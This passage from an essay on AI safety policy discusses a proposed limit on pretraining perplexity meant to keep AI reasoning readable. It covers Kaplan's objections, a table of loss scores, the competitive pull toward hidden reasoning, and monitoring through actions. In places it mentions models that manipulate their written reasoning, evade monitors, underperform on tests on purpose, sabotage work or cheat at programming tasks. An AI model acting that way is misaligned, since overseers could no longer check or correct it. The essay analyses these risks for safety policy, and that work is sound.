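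However, companies can't yet compare their scores. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to a common limit than OpenAI's models do. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need to test on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

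The milestone, "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", is less clearly defined than the limit. It could mean anything from a slightly better probe to a method that reliably finds aims that an independent team has planted in a model. If companies choose the definition after they reach the limit, they will be under pressure to choose one that is easy to meet.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

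The first is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

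A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training or the format of the test to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not be able to tell whether a subtler change to the training data was a trick.

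A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

The last objection is especially serious for written reasoning. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. A limit on loss might therefore keep models dependent on written reasoning but push developers towards training that makes it easier for models to manipulate that writing. The limit could also miss opaque designs. A developer could teach a model to reason in hidden steps after pretraining, as the Coconut experiments did, without changing the base model's score. The limit would count at least part of the effect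 of looping, because looping lowers perplexity. An agreement meant to preserve readable reasoning would also need to limit serial depth.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is much closer to what overseers want to know. But test results depend on how hard testers try to elicit it, and a model that recognised the test could deliberately underperform. Loss is cruder but easier to measure consistently.

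The two proposals are fairly similar. Pachocki also wants to use other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues note that he listed progress outside pretraining as one weakness of his idea. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage. Neither company has committed to a specific limit.

Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit, though they see more problems with it. They think current base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods and use them all at once when the limit ended, a concern that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also raises. Larsen and colleagues would limit research into these methods too. They still expect the delay to be worthwhile, provided a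 reasonable third party enforces the standard and improves it over time.

### Who pays for readable reasoning

Suppose two companies each spend $100 million a month running their models, and switching to hidden reasoning would cut that to $60 million. If only one company switches, it can lower its prices or spend the $40 million it saves on training. Its rival keeps paying for readable reasoning but gets little safety in return, because the first company's model could still cause an accident that affects everyone. Both might prefer that neither switched, but each has a reason to switch if it suspects that the other will.

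Reasoning in the invented tokens that Ramji and colleagues tested took about a twelfth as many tokens as written reasoning on one set of problems, so developers could be strongly tempted to give up readable reasoning. For now, opaque designs are harder to train and often less accurate, so developers may lose little by keeping reasoning readable. That will change if somebody makes one of these designs work well at scale.

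Companies sometimes accept sacrifices of this kind. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in 2026. But a temporary slowdown after a public failure is easier to justify to investors than permanently giving up a cheaper design to prevent a harm that hasn't happened.

An agreement would remove the disadvantage if each company could confirm that the others were keeping to it. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the most ambitious version, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly. Nearly everything one AI researcher could see, including model designs, would be visible to all the others, so the parties could agree to ban designs that worried them. Sharing designs would also teach every participant how to build the efficient opaque ones, so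 the plan would depend on everyone obeying the bans. Reporting only serial depth would reveal much less, though an inspector would still have to check the reported depth against the design.

Governments could impose such a requirement without waiting for companies to agree. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. A national law would apply equally to domestic competitors, but foreign companies could still gain an advantage by using opaque designs elsewhere.

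### Whether actions and alignment matter more

It may not be worth giving up much to preserve written reasoning if overseers can manage without it. A bank can block an agent's transfer to an unknown account without knowing why the agent attempted it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, so written reasoning is only one source among several. Restricting what an agent can access and checking what it does would also keep working if its developer changed the architecture.

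This approach is strongest where the action itself is plainly harmful or easy to reverse. It is weaker when a model fails a safety test on purpose or leaves a subtle flaw in a program, because an honest mistake can look the same. OpenAI's monitors usually did much better when given the reasoning as well as the actions. Actions that are hard to judge on their own will probably become more common as agents take on work that people can't easily check.

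Improving a model's aims would be better still, since a model that doesn't want to sabotage anything has nothing to hide. The programming experiment by Anwar and colleagues supports this priority, because getting the model to cheat less reduced undetected cheating more than better monitoring did. But AISI points out that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Developers therefore need a way to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only its behaviour in tests. Cotra observes that companies' alignment benchmarks can't settle this, because training may just have taught the models to do well on them. A developer that gave up readable reasoning to concentrate on alignment would therefore find it harder to tell whether that work had succeeded.
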